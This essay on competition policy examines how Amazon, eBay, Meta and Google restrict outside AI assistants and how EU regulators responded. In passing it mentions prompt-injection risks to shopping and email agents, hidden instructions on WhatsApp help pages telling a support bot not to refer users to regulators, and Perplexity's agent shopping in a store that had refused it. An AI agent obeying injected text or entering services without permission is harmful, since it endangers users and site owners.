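Amazon has several shopping agents and assistants. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasts Comet with Amazon's "Help Me Decide", which recommends a product but still needs a person to look at the site, and therefore at its advertisements. Then in November 2025, the month it sued Perplexity, Amazon let its assistant Rufus buy a product automatically once the price fell to a level the customer had chosen.

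Another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites. Amazon began testing it in April 2025. When a customer orders another brand's product in Amazon's app, Amazon's agent fills in the customer's name, address and payment details on the brand's own site. Around the start of 2026, owners of small shops complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out by email.

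Amazon was thus telling Perplexity to follow the example of delivery apps that had the shops' consent, while its own agent bought from shops that had never agreed. The cases differ in that Amazon let those shops opt out, whereas Perplexity kept sending its Assistant into a store that had explicitly refused it. Still, if silence counts as permission for Buy for Me, Amazon can hardly argue that an agent always needs a shop's consent in advance.

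### Amazon's and eBay's rules for outside agents

Amazon has restricted outside software in other ways. During 2025 it added crawlers and agents from several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, to its robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. The file does not block software that ignores the request.

Amazon's new terms for sellers, which took effect on 4 March 2026, cover the software that merchants use to manage prices, stock and listings. These agents must identify themselves as automated, follow Amazon's policy for agents and stop at once if Amazon tells them to. Amazon allows outside agents on these conditions even though a hijacked agent in a seller's account could do considerable damage, for example by cutting every price to a cent. Amazon may treat sellers' agents more generously than shoppers' agents for commercial reasons, since sellers'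 agents help fill its store while shoppers' agents may bypass its advertising. It may also have practical reasons, since it has a contract with each seller and many sellers have used automated tools for years.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that the company expected to work with outside shopping agents over time, but he complained that current ones often got prices and delivery estimates wrong. A shop could prevent many of these errors by giving agents accurate data through an API.

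eBay acted through its contract alone. Its user agreement of 20 February 2026 forbids automated tools without its express permission, and names "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. The mention of human review suggests that eBay worries about mistaken or unwanted purchases, which is a real problem in auctions and sales between individuals, where a canceled order hurts a private seller. But the ban covers automated access in general, so an agent that left the final button to the user would not clearly be safe from it. eBay has also been testing a shopping agent of its own. Its rule is at least clear and public, and unlike Amazon's suit against Perplexity it does not ask a court to treat the agent's maker as a hacker.

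### How the security reason holds up

When Amazon sued, Comet's security risk was already documented, and outsiders had shown how the attacks worked. This evidence justified some restriction on Comet, at least until Perplexity could show that it had fixed the flaws, but it does not justify restricting every other agent in the same way. Amazon needs evidence about Google's and OpenAI's agents to justify its plan to exclude them, and eBay needs evidence that no class of agent is safe enough to admit if it is to justify its general ban.

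Amazon's own agents face some of the same dangers. Rufus can buy without a person at the screen, and it works in a store full of text written by sellers and reviewers. Buy for Me reads other companies' pages. But neither needs access to the customer's email, so a successful attack could do less harm than the one Brave demonstrated on Comet. Amazon may therefore treat Comet more strictly, as long as it would accept an outside agent with equally narrow access.

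Amazon had milder options than a ban. It could require a code from the customer's phone for any order to a new address or above a certain amount, whether a person or an agent placed it. This would work even against an agent that hid its identity, unless the agent could also read the code. Amazon would lose some impulse purchases and annoy customers who shop without an agent. Amazon also tried a milder option when it asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant. Perplexity refused, which weakened its complaint that Amazon went straight to a ban.

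The timing gives little support to the charge that Amazon's objection was a pretext. Amazon objected to Perplexity's purchases in November 2024, before it began testing Buy for Me and a year before Rufus could buy automatically. Amazon also didn't invite Perplexity in and then change its mind, as Facebook did with developers. But Rufus already existed, and Amazon's advertising business is much older than any of these agents, so Amazon could still have had a commercial motive.

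We don't yet know what Amazon will require in return for access. Its 2024 understanding with Perplexity left open the possibility of allowing agents on agreed terms, and eBay's rule allows any agent that gets its permission. Terms that require security tests, limits on what an agent can buy and quick reporting of attacks would support the reasons Amazon and eBay have given. Those reasons would not be supported if an agent could get in by paying a commission or promising to show sponsored products, without changing how it handles malicious text.

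## WhatsApp: a ban on rival assistants, then a fee

Meta let outside AI assistants operate openly on WhatsApp for two and a half years before it banned them in October 2025, whereas Perplexity entered Amazon's store after Amazon had told it to stay out. Meta said that the assistants put load on its systems and that it had built the service for a different purpose. Neither is a security reason in the narrow sense, so this case mainly tests a technical justification. After the European Commission objected, Meta replaced the ban with a fee. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to let the assistants back in for free.

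### How an assistant works inside WhatsApp

The WhatsApp Business API connects a company's systems to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can send boarding passes or answer passengers automatically. The law professor Thibault Schrepel (2026) recounts in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia arrived on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025.

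Such an assistant appears to the user as another contact. When she sends a question to ChatGPT's number, WhatsApp passes it through the API to OpenAI's servers, where a model writes an answer that the API returns to the chat. OpenAI receives her messages to that number, but not her conversations with other people. Poke, from the start-up Interaction, works the same way but is closer to an agent, because users can also connect it to their email and calendar. The EU case covers all general-purpose assistants, whether they act for the user or only answer questions.

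Meta charges businesses for template messages, which are notices it has approved in advance, such as delivery alerts and advertisements. Ordinary replies in a conversation that the customer started are service messages, which were free from November 2024 until the ban. Nearly everything an assistant sends is a service message, so ChatGPT could answer any number of questions over Meta's systems without paying Meta.

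### The ban and Meta's reasons

The terms of 15 October 2025 barred AI companies from the API if an assistant was the main thing they offered there. A travel company could still run a support bot, even one built on the same model as ChatGPT. The ban applied to new assistants at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their assistants from WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

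PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* reports Meta's explanation to the news site TechCrunch. Meta said the API exists "to help businesses provide customer support and send relevant updates". It added that general-purpose chatbots had burdened its systems with many more messages and needed a kind of support it was not ready to provide.

The argument about purpose is partly commercial. Meta had designed the product for businesses that would pay to reach their customers, and the assistants mostly used the free part. A company can reasonably object to that, but the objection is a better reason to charge for the free part than to ban one kind of user.

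### From the ban to the order

Italy acted first. Its competition authority had been investigating since July 2025 how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November it widened the case to cover the new terms, and it then ordered Meta to suspend them during the investigation, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes. The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, which at first excluded Italy. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary order.

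On 4 March Meta reopened the API to assistants for €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. The European Commission (2026) replied in April that replacing the ban with prices that had a similar effect did not change its preliminary view. It also extended its case to Italy. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May, during which the two sides would discuss a settlement. They did not reach one, and the order followed on 9 June.

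| Date | Terms for outside assistants in most of the EU |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Open, with free replies |
| 15 October 2025 | Closed to new assistants |
| 15 January 2026 | Closed to all outside assistants |
| 4 March 2026 | Open, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message |
| June 2026 | Open, with free replies, by order of the Commission |

The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

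### Interim measures

The Commission calls such an order an interim measure. It resembles the preliminary injunction Amazon sought against Perplexity, except that a regulator imposes it without first going to court. To impose one, the Commission must find that the company has "at first sight" broken competition law and that waiting for a final decision would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission relied on general competition law here because the Digital Markets Act's duty to share functions with outside software does not cover messaging services. It applied that duty to Android a month later.

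The Commission rarely uses this power. It last did so in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, gave that year when she announced the order (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), published the same day, mistakenly dates the Broadcom decision to 2009.

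In an earlier case, in 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a seller of pharmaceutical sales data, but a court suspended them within months. The court seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew the measures, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

The argument for acting early is strong in a young market, because a start-up that loses its users in January may shut down before a court rules in its favor. Vine shut down before the FTC sued Facebook. Even so, the WhatsApp order came six months after the Commission opened its case and almost five months after the ban took full effect, a long time for a small company to be without its main channel.

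### How the Commission answered Meta's arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access.

Since the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company has generally had to share its infrastructure only if competitors can't do without it. Assistants can do without WhatsApp, because people can open ChatGPT in a browser or install its app, so Meta's argument about need would have been strong under the older law. But in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that this condition does not apply to a platform that a company developed for others to use. The Commission applied that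 judgment to WhatsApp and, Schrepel reports, concluded that "access does not need to be indispensable". Meta had built the API for outside businesses and had let assistants use it, so the Commission treated the ban as an unjustified closure of an open platform.

Schrepel found no other decision citing *Android Auto* among the 676 Commission decisions he examined, so the courts have yet to test this use of it. Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistants or merely attractive. If the courts apply that test, Meta has a good chance of winning.

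The Commission also rejected the argument that forced sharing discourages investment, reasoning that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". That is true of this API, but the ruling gives other companies the reason Farrell and Weiser described for staying closed, or at least a reason to put limits in their terms from the start.

On technical strain, Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. She added that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to resume what it had been doing until January.

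### Was the load real?

A shortage of capacity can justify a restriction. If assistants overload a system that hospitals use for appointment reminders, everyone's messages may arrive late, and building more capacity takes time and money. But a claimed shortage is easy to check, because a company that runs short of capacity has records of traffic, delays and costs. Meta has not published such figures to support a ban.

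A rough calculation suggests that the assistants were a small part of WhatsApp's total traffic. Even if all 50 million people who had ever tried ChatGPT there had exchanged 20 messages with it every day, which is surely far too high, the total would have been one billion messages a day. That is 1% of the roughly 100 billion a day that WhatsApp said it carried in 2020. But the business API is a separate and smaller part of the system, and Meta may have built it for occasional notices instead of long conversations. Assistants could have strained it while barely affecting WhatsApp as a whole.

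If so, Meta could have chosen a milder measure than a ban, such as limiting how many messages each company may send per second or charging every business above a certain volume. Either rule would have targeted the load itself. The ban instead depended on what kind of service the sender offered, so it excluded a new assistant with a hundred users but allowed a busy airline bot.

Meta's own products also produce automated messages. Meta could answer that it plans capacity for Meta AI, which, unlike ChatGPT, does not depend on the business API. But in June 2026 Meta began releasing an agent worldwide that answers customers for businesses on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*). The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) put the release only days before the Commission's order. If WhatsApp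 could handle a global increase in automated replies by then, the shortage had either ended or never been severe.

The timing adds to the doubt, because Meta AI reached WhatsApp users in Europe in March 2025 and the ban on its competitors came seven months later. That resembles Facebook's treatment of developers, whom it welcomed while they helped it grow. But the timing also has an innocent explanation, since assistants became much more popular during 2025 and would have increased the load. Meta also never recruited the assistants in particular, but had written terms that didn't exclude them.

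### What the fee changed

Replacing a ban with a fee weakens an argument about load less than it would weaken one about security, because charging per message is a normal way to ration capacity and pay for more of it. But the fee does show that Meta could handle the traffic. Its offer of a free month also showed this, although few companies would rebuild a service for one month, and the offer may have cost Meta little.

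For a free assistant that people used often, the fee would have worked much like the ban, as the Commission concluded. A user who received ten replies a day would cost the assistant's maker between €14.70 and €39.69 in a 30-day month. That is in the range of a subscription to a leading assistant, and many users of such assistants pay nothing. A paid service whose customers wrote once a day might have survived, since each customer would cost it €1.47 to €3.97 a month.

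The fee looks like an ordinary commercial price rather than a charge for server load. The highest rate was 2.7 times the lowest, depending on the recipient's country, but a short text puts about the same load on a server whichever European country the reader is in. Business messaging prices commonly vary by country, reflecting what customers in each market will pay. Meta set the fee at a level that few of its competitors could afford.

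The Commission did not say what fee would be lawful, which leaves Meta with little guidance on how to charge. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, notes that Ribera called Meta's fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no details. A fee based on the measured cost of messages, and equal for every business that sends them, would be the easiest to defend.

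### Who pays for free access

Meta's best objection to the order is that it benefits some of the world's largest companies. In a statement Chan quotes, Meta complained that OpenAI could now use the "paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free" while many European companies paid. heise online's *AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports an earlier version of the argument, in which a small French bakery that takes croissant orders on WhatsApp ends up covering OpenAI's costs.

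The bakery example was misleading when Meta used it in April 2026. At that time, the bakery could answer its customers for free and paid only for messages such as advertisements. The companies offering rival assistants wanted the same free replies.

The objection has become much stronger since then. Meta resumed charging all businesses for service messages on 1 October 2026, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The bakery now pays for each reply, while the order entitles OpenAI to send replies in Europe for free. Schrepel found no earlier order in which the Commission set a price of zero under the EU's ban on abuse of dominance.

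The Commission can answer that a temporary order should restore the earlier situation, and that it is easier to calculate Meta's loss than to revive a failed start-up. Small firms were also among the complainants, which GDN Online lists as Poke's developer, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor. But protecting them does not require unlimited free service for OpenAI and Microsoft. The Commission could let Meta charge assistants what it charges other businesses, such as bakeries, or give each company a free allowance large enough for a start-up.

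### Appeal, other countries and the return of rivals

Meta said it would appeal, but the order still applied in December 2026. Authorities in Brazil and Türkiye have also required Meta to admit outside assistants. The ban continues elsewhere. On 4 December Meta told Twin, a Paris start-up with an assistant on WhatsApp, to stop sending ordinary replies outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil by 4 January 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*).

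The notice casts doubt on Meta's argument about load. Twin may continue only in the places where regulators intervened, yet its messages put the same demand on the system in Canada as in France. Meta had been willing to carry them in Europe for a fee, so it could have offered Twin a price elsewhere too.

It is less clear how many assistants the order brought back. Interaction said it was "very happy" with the decision, and Twin is operating in Europe. But WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reported in June that neither of the two providers that left had confirmed plans to return. They may have moved their users to their own apps by then. As Zhang and Xu's model would predict, a company also has little reason to rebuild a service that could lose access again after a successful appeal or in 2029.

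### Minors, private chats and scams

The Commission was deciding a competition case, and Meta did not justify its ban on grounds of child protection, privacy or fraud. All three still matter to users, and a narrower restriction might have addressed them.

Child safety is the most serious concern. Mendes (2026) reports in *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* that Meta added restrictions on Meta AI to the controls parents have over teenagers' accounts. An outside assistant appears in WhatsApp as an ordinary contact, so a limit on Meta AI may not affect it. A teenager using it through WhatsApp may also avoid the age checks and parental controls in the assistant's own app. Meta could require assistants to respect a signal that the user is a minor, or let parents block them as a group. Excluding every outside assistant for adults as well goes much further than this risk requires,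 and it assumes that Meta AI is safer for children. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had permitted its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta then said it had removed that provision.

The privacy argument is harder to judge. An assistant has to read a question to answer it, so encryption can't hide the question from the company behind the assistant. Some users may assume it does, because WhatsApp is known for encryption that lets only the people in a chat read it. A user may also forward a friend's messages to an assistant without asking, much as Facebook users once shared their friends' data with apps. But both problems also arise with Meta AI, and a clear notice at the start of each chat would warn people about them. With an assistant such as Poke, the larger danger is prompt injection through the user's email. Removing Poke from WhatsApp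 does not remove that danger if its users reach it through another messaging service.

Fraud is a problem on WhatsApp, which said in August 2025 that it had closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in half a year. The ban on assistants did little to address it, because ChatGPT and Luzia were openly identified and could send service messages only to people who wrote to them first, while scammers typically make the first contact. An open API does make it easier for a criminal to imitate a popular assistant and ask users for passwords, so Meta needs to verify who runs each account. Meanwhile, Meta has made automation easier for other businesses. *You can now let AI handle the setup of your Meta WhatsApp* (Hale, 2026) describes a September 2026 feature that lets AI agents set up a company's WhatsApp chats.

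Users also need honest help from the assistant that remains. Rijo (2026) reported in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that 80 of 545 WhatsApp help pages contained hidden instructions for a support bot, including one not to refer users to regulators. WhatsApp blamed a bug, which may be true, and the support bot is separate from Meta AI. But a user who can also ask an outside assistant is less likely to miss advice to contact a regulator.

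The order may make some of these protections harder to add. Meta can still act against assistants that break the rules in force before October 2025, but those rules contained nothing specific to assistants, and the Commission has required Meta to keep them for up to three years. A new rule on minors or verified identity could look like another attempt to keep competitors out. The Commission could prevent this by approving safety conditions that apply equally to Meta AI.

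## Android: the EU order to give rival assistants the same access as Gemini

Google had never given user-installed assistants on Android most of the access that Gemini has. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the WhatsApp order, the European Commission told Google to provide that access. This requires new engineering, whereas the WhatsApp order only required Meta to resume an earlier practice. The decision lets Google require a security check before outside assistants get some of the most sensitive functions, so much of the dispute is now about who sets and runs that check.

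### Article 6(7) and its exception

Under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other firms effective interoperability, free of charge, with the hardware and software features that its own services use. For example, if Gemini can read the screen, the maker of another assistant can ask for the same ability.

As an exception, the article allows the gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, the virtual assistant or the features concerned, but the gatekeeper has to justify them. Google therefore has to explain how a restriction prevents a specific danger and why a milder one would not.

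The rule is short and leaves a lot to argue about, but the European Commission can settle the details in specification proceedings, which its *DMA.100220* describes. It has three months to send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings and publish draft measures for comment, and six months in all to adopt binding measures. In this case it opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published the draft on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such proceedings can't end in a fine because they don't assess whether the gatekeeper has broken the law, but Google still has to carry out any binding measures.

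Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, contrasts the Act's direct duties with case-by-case antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Android decision took less than six months, but Google has another year to comply. Users will therefore have waited about 18 months from the start of the proceedings, a long time in such a fast-changing market.

### What Gemini could do and other assistants could not

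When a woman's partner messages her to ask for her flight number, an Android phone can find it in her email and offer it before she looks for it. If she asks for her usual dish from a restaurant, Gemini can choose it in the delivery app and fill in the address, using the same kind of virtual window as for groceries. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google reserved such abilities for its own services. An assistant that she installed herself could talk about the restaurant, but Android would not let it operate the delivery app in the same way. Google had described Computer Control, the framework behind the virtual window, as a tool for AI agents and assistants in general, but in practice kept it for Gemini and other Google services.

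The decision covers 11 features in four groups: ways to invoke an assistant, the context it can see, the actions it can take and the phone resources it can use.

| Group | Feature | What an outside assistant gains | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Opens with a long press | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Responds to its own spoken phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
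| Context | Central access to app data | Searches data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Makes suggestions from screen contents, location and similar signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Uses functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
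| Actions | Screen automation | Works other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Uses them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Runs them under the same conditions as Google's models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finishes tasks while the user is not looking at it | No |

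Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts 12 features instead of 11. This seems to be because it counts integration with Google's own services separately, while the Commission treats access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps as part of structured integration.

Gemini works in a loop in which a user calls it, it reads the situation, and it acts, using computing power throughout. According to the same commentary, the Commission opened all four groups together because a gap at any one stage would make competition unrealistic. The French advertising remedy left such a gap, since it gave publishers easier access to tools that still worked badly with Google's buying side.

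The order binds Google but not the companies whose apps an assistant would use. A shop that objects to outside agents, as Amazon does, could refuse to offer functions through structured integration and look for ways to resist screen automation too. Gemini might then have an advantage from a private agreement with the shop, and an order about the operating system can't remove that advantage.

### Price, defaults and deadlines

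Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own. The access must work as well as Google's own, without needlessly cumbersome settings or additional friction for users. Google may not make it depend on whether the assistant is the phone's default. When Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, outside assistants must get it at the same time as Google's services.

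Google must ship the features with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028, with Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. A user could then call one assistant to translate and another to shop without changing a setting in between.

Phone makers may still choose which assistant to preinstall and set as the default, and they may sell that position. Google can therefore keep paying to make Gemini the default, which most users never change. The order lets an outside assistant do the same work as Gemini once a user has chosen it, but does little to encourage that choice.

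### How the certification scheme works

Under the decision, Google may impose conditions on five of the 11 features, those marked "Yes" in the table. Google's first response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, could leave the impression that any app must now get deep access without a check. It said that phone makers already vet assistants, and that the ruling would grant outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards". Three weeks after the decision, two of Google's security executives acknowledged in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) that the decision allows conditions, and said they appreciated this.

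The decision calls these five restricted features. They let an assistant search a person's data and act across her apps, which is also where a prompt injection could do the most harm. Access to them will open in stages:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms, on which the Commission and outside firms can comment.
2. By 1 May 2027, Google publishes the final terms and starts taking applications.
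3. Google or an independent certifier decides on each application within four weeks.
4. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and can use the restricted features when Google releases them.

An assistant maker that applied on the first day would have an answer by 29 May 2027, nine weeks before the last date for opening the features. Providers of services that do not use AI can apply through a separate process.

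The conditions must be objective and must not discriminate between firms. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may require an assistant to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it understand what a user wants and act on it without help, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also require the developer to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and to have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack.

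The reasoning requirement makes more sense as a way to limit deep access to software that needs it than as a security test, since a simple program can be safer than a clever one. Similarly, an app reviewer might refuse a game access to health data because the game doesn't need it. But Google could also set the requirement so high that only the largest AI companies meet it.

The order bars Google from attaching commercial requirements to access, such as a share of an assistant's sales or promotion of Google Search. Google therefore can't drop a security objection in return for payment, which would be a sign that the objection was a pretext.

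If Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm, it may temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features. It can also revoke the assistant's certificate. The developer can appeal, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal.

The four-week limit protects applicants from endless testing. It leaves enough time for thousands of automated attacks, though perhaps not for skilled testers to invent new ones. A bigger problem is that a developer can replace the model behind an assistant the day after the assistant passes. The monitoring condition addresses this only if someone checks that the monitoring happens, so Google's terms will need to specify which changes require a new test.

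### What changed after the April draft

The Commission's draft would have given all apps, including those that users install themselves, equal access to 13 features, with most deadlines in early 2027. The final decision moved those deadlines to August 2027, dropped proactive suggestions as a separate feature and introduced certification.

The final text also replaced some of the draft's precise technical duties with broader ones. The draft required Google to create an API, or open an existing one, through which developers could register the sound of their own wake phrase. The final text requires only that developers be able to register it. Wolters Kluwer considers this a loss because outsiders can test a documented API against what Google promised, while an ability that Google may provide in any way it likes is harder to check.

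That is a good point, but the European banks also had documented APIs, and some still obstructed outside firms with extra logins and forms. A duty to achieve equal results would have covered those obstacles, which a duty to publish an API might not have done. The best rule would contain both duties, and the final decision still requires complete and accurate documentation for any API that matters to the measures.

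Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of report, some of them monthly. Under the decision, Google must automatically supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and must supply the others if the Commission asks. The commentary uses a political science distinction between "fire alarms", where the people affected notice a problem and complain, and "police patrols", where the regulator looks for problems itself. Without a public version of a report, small developers can't notice problems in it and complain.

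### The 2025 decision on Apple's iOS

Certification is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision on Apple a year earlier. In March 2025, the Commission specified how Apple must open iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to connected devices such as other companies' smartwatches and headphones. It rejected Apple's argument for more control over who got access.

The Commission held that a gatekeeper may not decide which third parties benefit from Article 6(7), because that would require a case-by-case assessment that lawmakers had rejected. It also read the exception narrowly. Lawmakers had considered letting gatekeepers justify restrictions on grounds of cybersecurity and user data protection, but settled on integrity alone. A gatekeeper could not justify a measure by "the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper". The Commission reasoned that trust was a subjective judgment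 that no outsider could verify.

The Android decision allows conditions on privacy and security as well as integrity, and some of these come close to being a test of whether Google trusts the developer. Wolters Kluwer calls this a blatant contradiction and argues that the decision gives Google back some of the control the Commission had taken away.

The most likely explanation, which the commentary itself gives, is that the Commission sees agents as riskier than connected devices. That view is reasonable, because an agent can read a user's email, open her bank's app and follow an instruction that a stranger put in a message, while a pair of headphones may leak what she listens to. A gatekeeper also can't confine an agent as easily as it can confine a watch.

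Greater risk justifies a stricter check but leaves open who should run it. A public body could apply the same conditions to Gemini and its competitors, as financial regulators do for firms that connect to banks. The Commission instead chose Google to run the check, although Google has the most to lose from a strong competing assistant, and tried to limit the company's discretion with deadlines, outside certifiers and a ban on discrimination.

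Whether those limits work depends on terms that Google has yet to write. "Adequately hardened" could mean that an assistant must resist a stated share of attacks in a published test, which any developer could run before applying, or it could mean whatever Google's reviewers think is adequate. Google could remove most of the suspicion by putting Gemini through the same test and publishing the result. It would then struggle to justify refusing an outside assistant that did better than Gemini.

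*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing published before the draft, proposed instead that deep access depend on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Public rules would then define the standard, and Google would have less room to shape it. But somebody still has to work out how to test an agent. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that a European standard for securing AI, released in December 2025, does not yet cover threats specific to agents. This lack of standards also explains some of the vagueness in the Commission's conditions.

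### Google's security case

Google's executives make three specific objections to the final measures, and these deserve more attention than the general warnings around them.

They object that ambient data is not a restricted feature, so any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is what spyware makers want. Google describes this access as hidden. The Commission answers that outside services get it only under the same conditions of "user consent and awareness" as Google's own, so if Google's assistant has to show a light while it listens, rival assistants must too.

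The Commission's answer addresses secret recording, but not consent that is obtained by deception or given by someone else. A fake sleep-tracking app could ask for the microphone, show the indicator light all night and record the bedroom. An abusive husband could install an app on his wife's phone and give the consent himself. Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, so the added danger comes from constant access in the background. It is hard to see why an assistant can be required to have a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to receive a live stream of everything on the screen. Google seems right that ambient data belongs on the restricted list, and the Commission could add it without giving up the rest of the order.

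Kleidermacher and Liderman also write that, under the order, users must be able to bypass certification and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation. They call such loopholes a gift to scammers. A caller posing as a bank employee could persuade a frightened customer to install a "security assistant" and turn on the bypass. The app could then open her real banking app. The Commission's public explanation doesn't mention a bypass, and Wolters Kluwer's account presents certification as a requirement for competing assistants, so it is unclear how broad the bypass will be.

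Letting users override a refusal would still be useful, because otherwise no one could get around Google's mistakes. Android has long let people install apps from outside Google Play after a warning. Google could make an override take effect only after a day's delay, never during a phone call, and never for banking apps. These limits would cause informed users little inconvenience and would stop scammers from rushing victims into an override. But the decision bars additional friction for users, so Google would have to justify the delay as a strictly necessary and proportionate way to protect integrity.

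Google's remaining objection is to the independent certifiers, which it says could admit an app "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". It wants the final say on every approval, suspension and revocation. Its argument is fair, because it can see attacks across billions of phones while a laboratory sees only the product it tests. But according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and can suspend an assistant when it finds serious harm. Google's description may be accurate for a single approval, but it omits these powers, which let Google react quickly to an attack that a laboratory missed. A final say over each approval would mainly add the power to reject a competitor that an independent expert had found safe.

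### Vetting by phone makers and the evidence on fraud

Google's executives also argue that Android already has a good system. Phone makers can build an outside assistant deeply into their devices after vetting it. Other assistants work inside the sandbox, where tens of millions of people use them every day. The executives add that third parties lack the same incentives to protect a customer's device.

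A phone maker does suffer some of the consequences when an assistant fails. But the existing system shows that outside assistants can have deep access safely if someone examines them first. That supports requiring a check, but gives no reason to offer it only to assistants that a phone maker backs. A phone maker's approval has also not always been a reliable safeguard, as Kotzias and colleagues' findings on preinstalled Android software showed.

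Most of the figures in Google's post describe fraud in general, including an estimate that scams cost the world $442 billion in one year and a survey in which 44% of people encountered a scam on their phones every day. These figures show that criminals would try to exploit any weak point in the new access, but not how often an outside assistant would be that weak point or whether Gemini would do better.

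Twelve security specialists signed the post. The text they signed supports closer consultation with experts but does not endorse each of Google's objections. Several of them work for firms that test or certify products, including DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB, so they know the subject well but may also gain work from stricter certification. One signatory, David Rogers, had called the proposals "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world", but he was describing the April draft, which did not yet include the certification scheme. Another, Rubén Lirio, had warned against opening capabilities first and protecting them later. Under the final timetable, Google must publish the conditions for the five restricted features three months before it has to open those features, which is the order Lirio wanted.

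Apple (2026) also told the Commission in May that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Critics see a campaign shared by Google and Apple. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, describes a Brussels conference panel on secure AI in operating systems that did not discuss design choices and technical protections. He also notes that millions of people connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex to their desktop computers every week. This use shows that people want such access and that companies can offer it without the operating system's owner choosing the agent. It is weaker evidence that the access is safe, because many of these users are programmers, who can judge a strange request better than most phone users.

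The Commission has also made excessive claims. The day after the decision, Ribera said consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*, 2026). No one can promise that about an agent that reads messages from strangers, whether Google or someone else makes it.

### Will anyone use the access?

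John Gruber doubts that the order will achieve much even if Google obeys it. In *European Commission* (2026), published on his technology blog Daring Fireball, he predicts that no major assistant will support features that exist only on Android and only in the EU. He cites the example of browser engines, the software that turns a page's code into what people see. Apple built a complex set of interfaces so that other companies could bring their own engines to iPhones in Europe, but none has. He expects Google to waste engineers' time in the same way, and Europeans to have to click through more permission screens to use Gemini.

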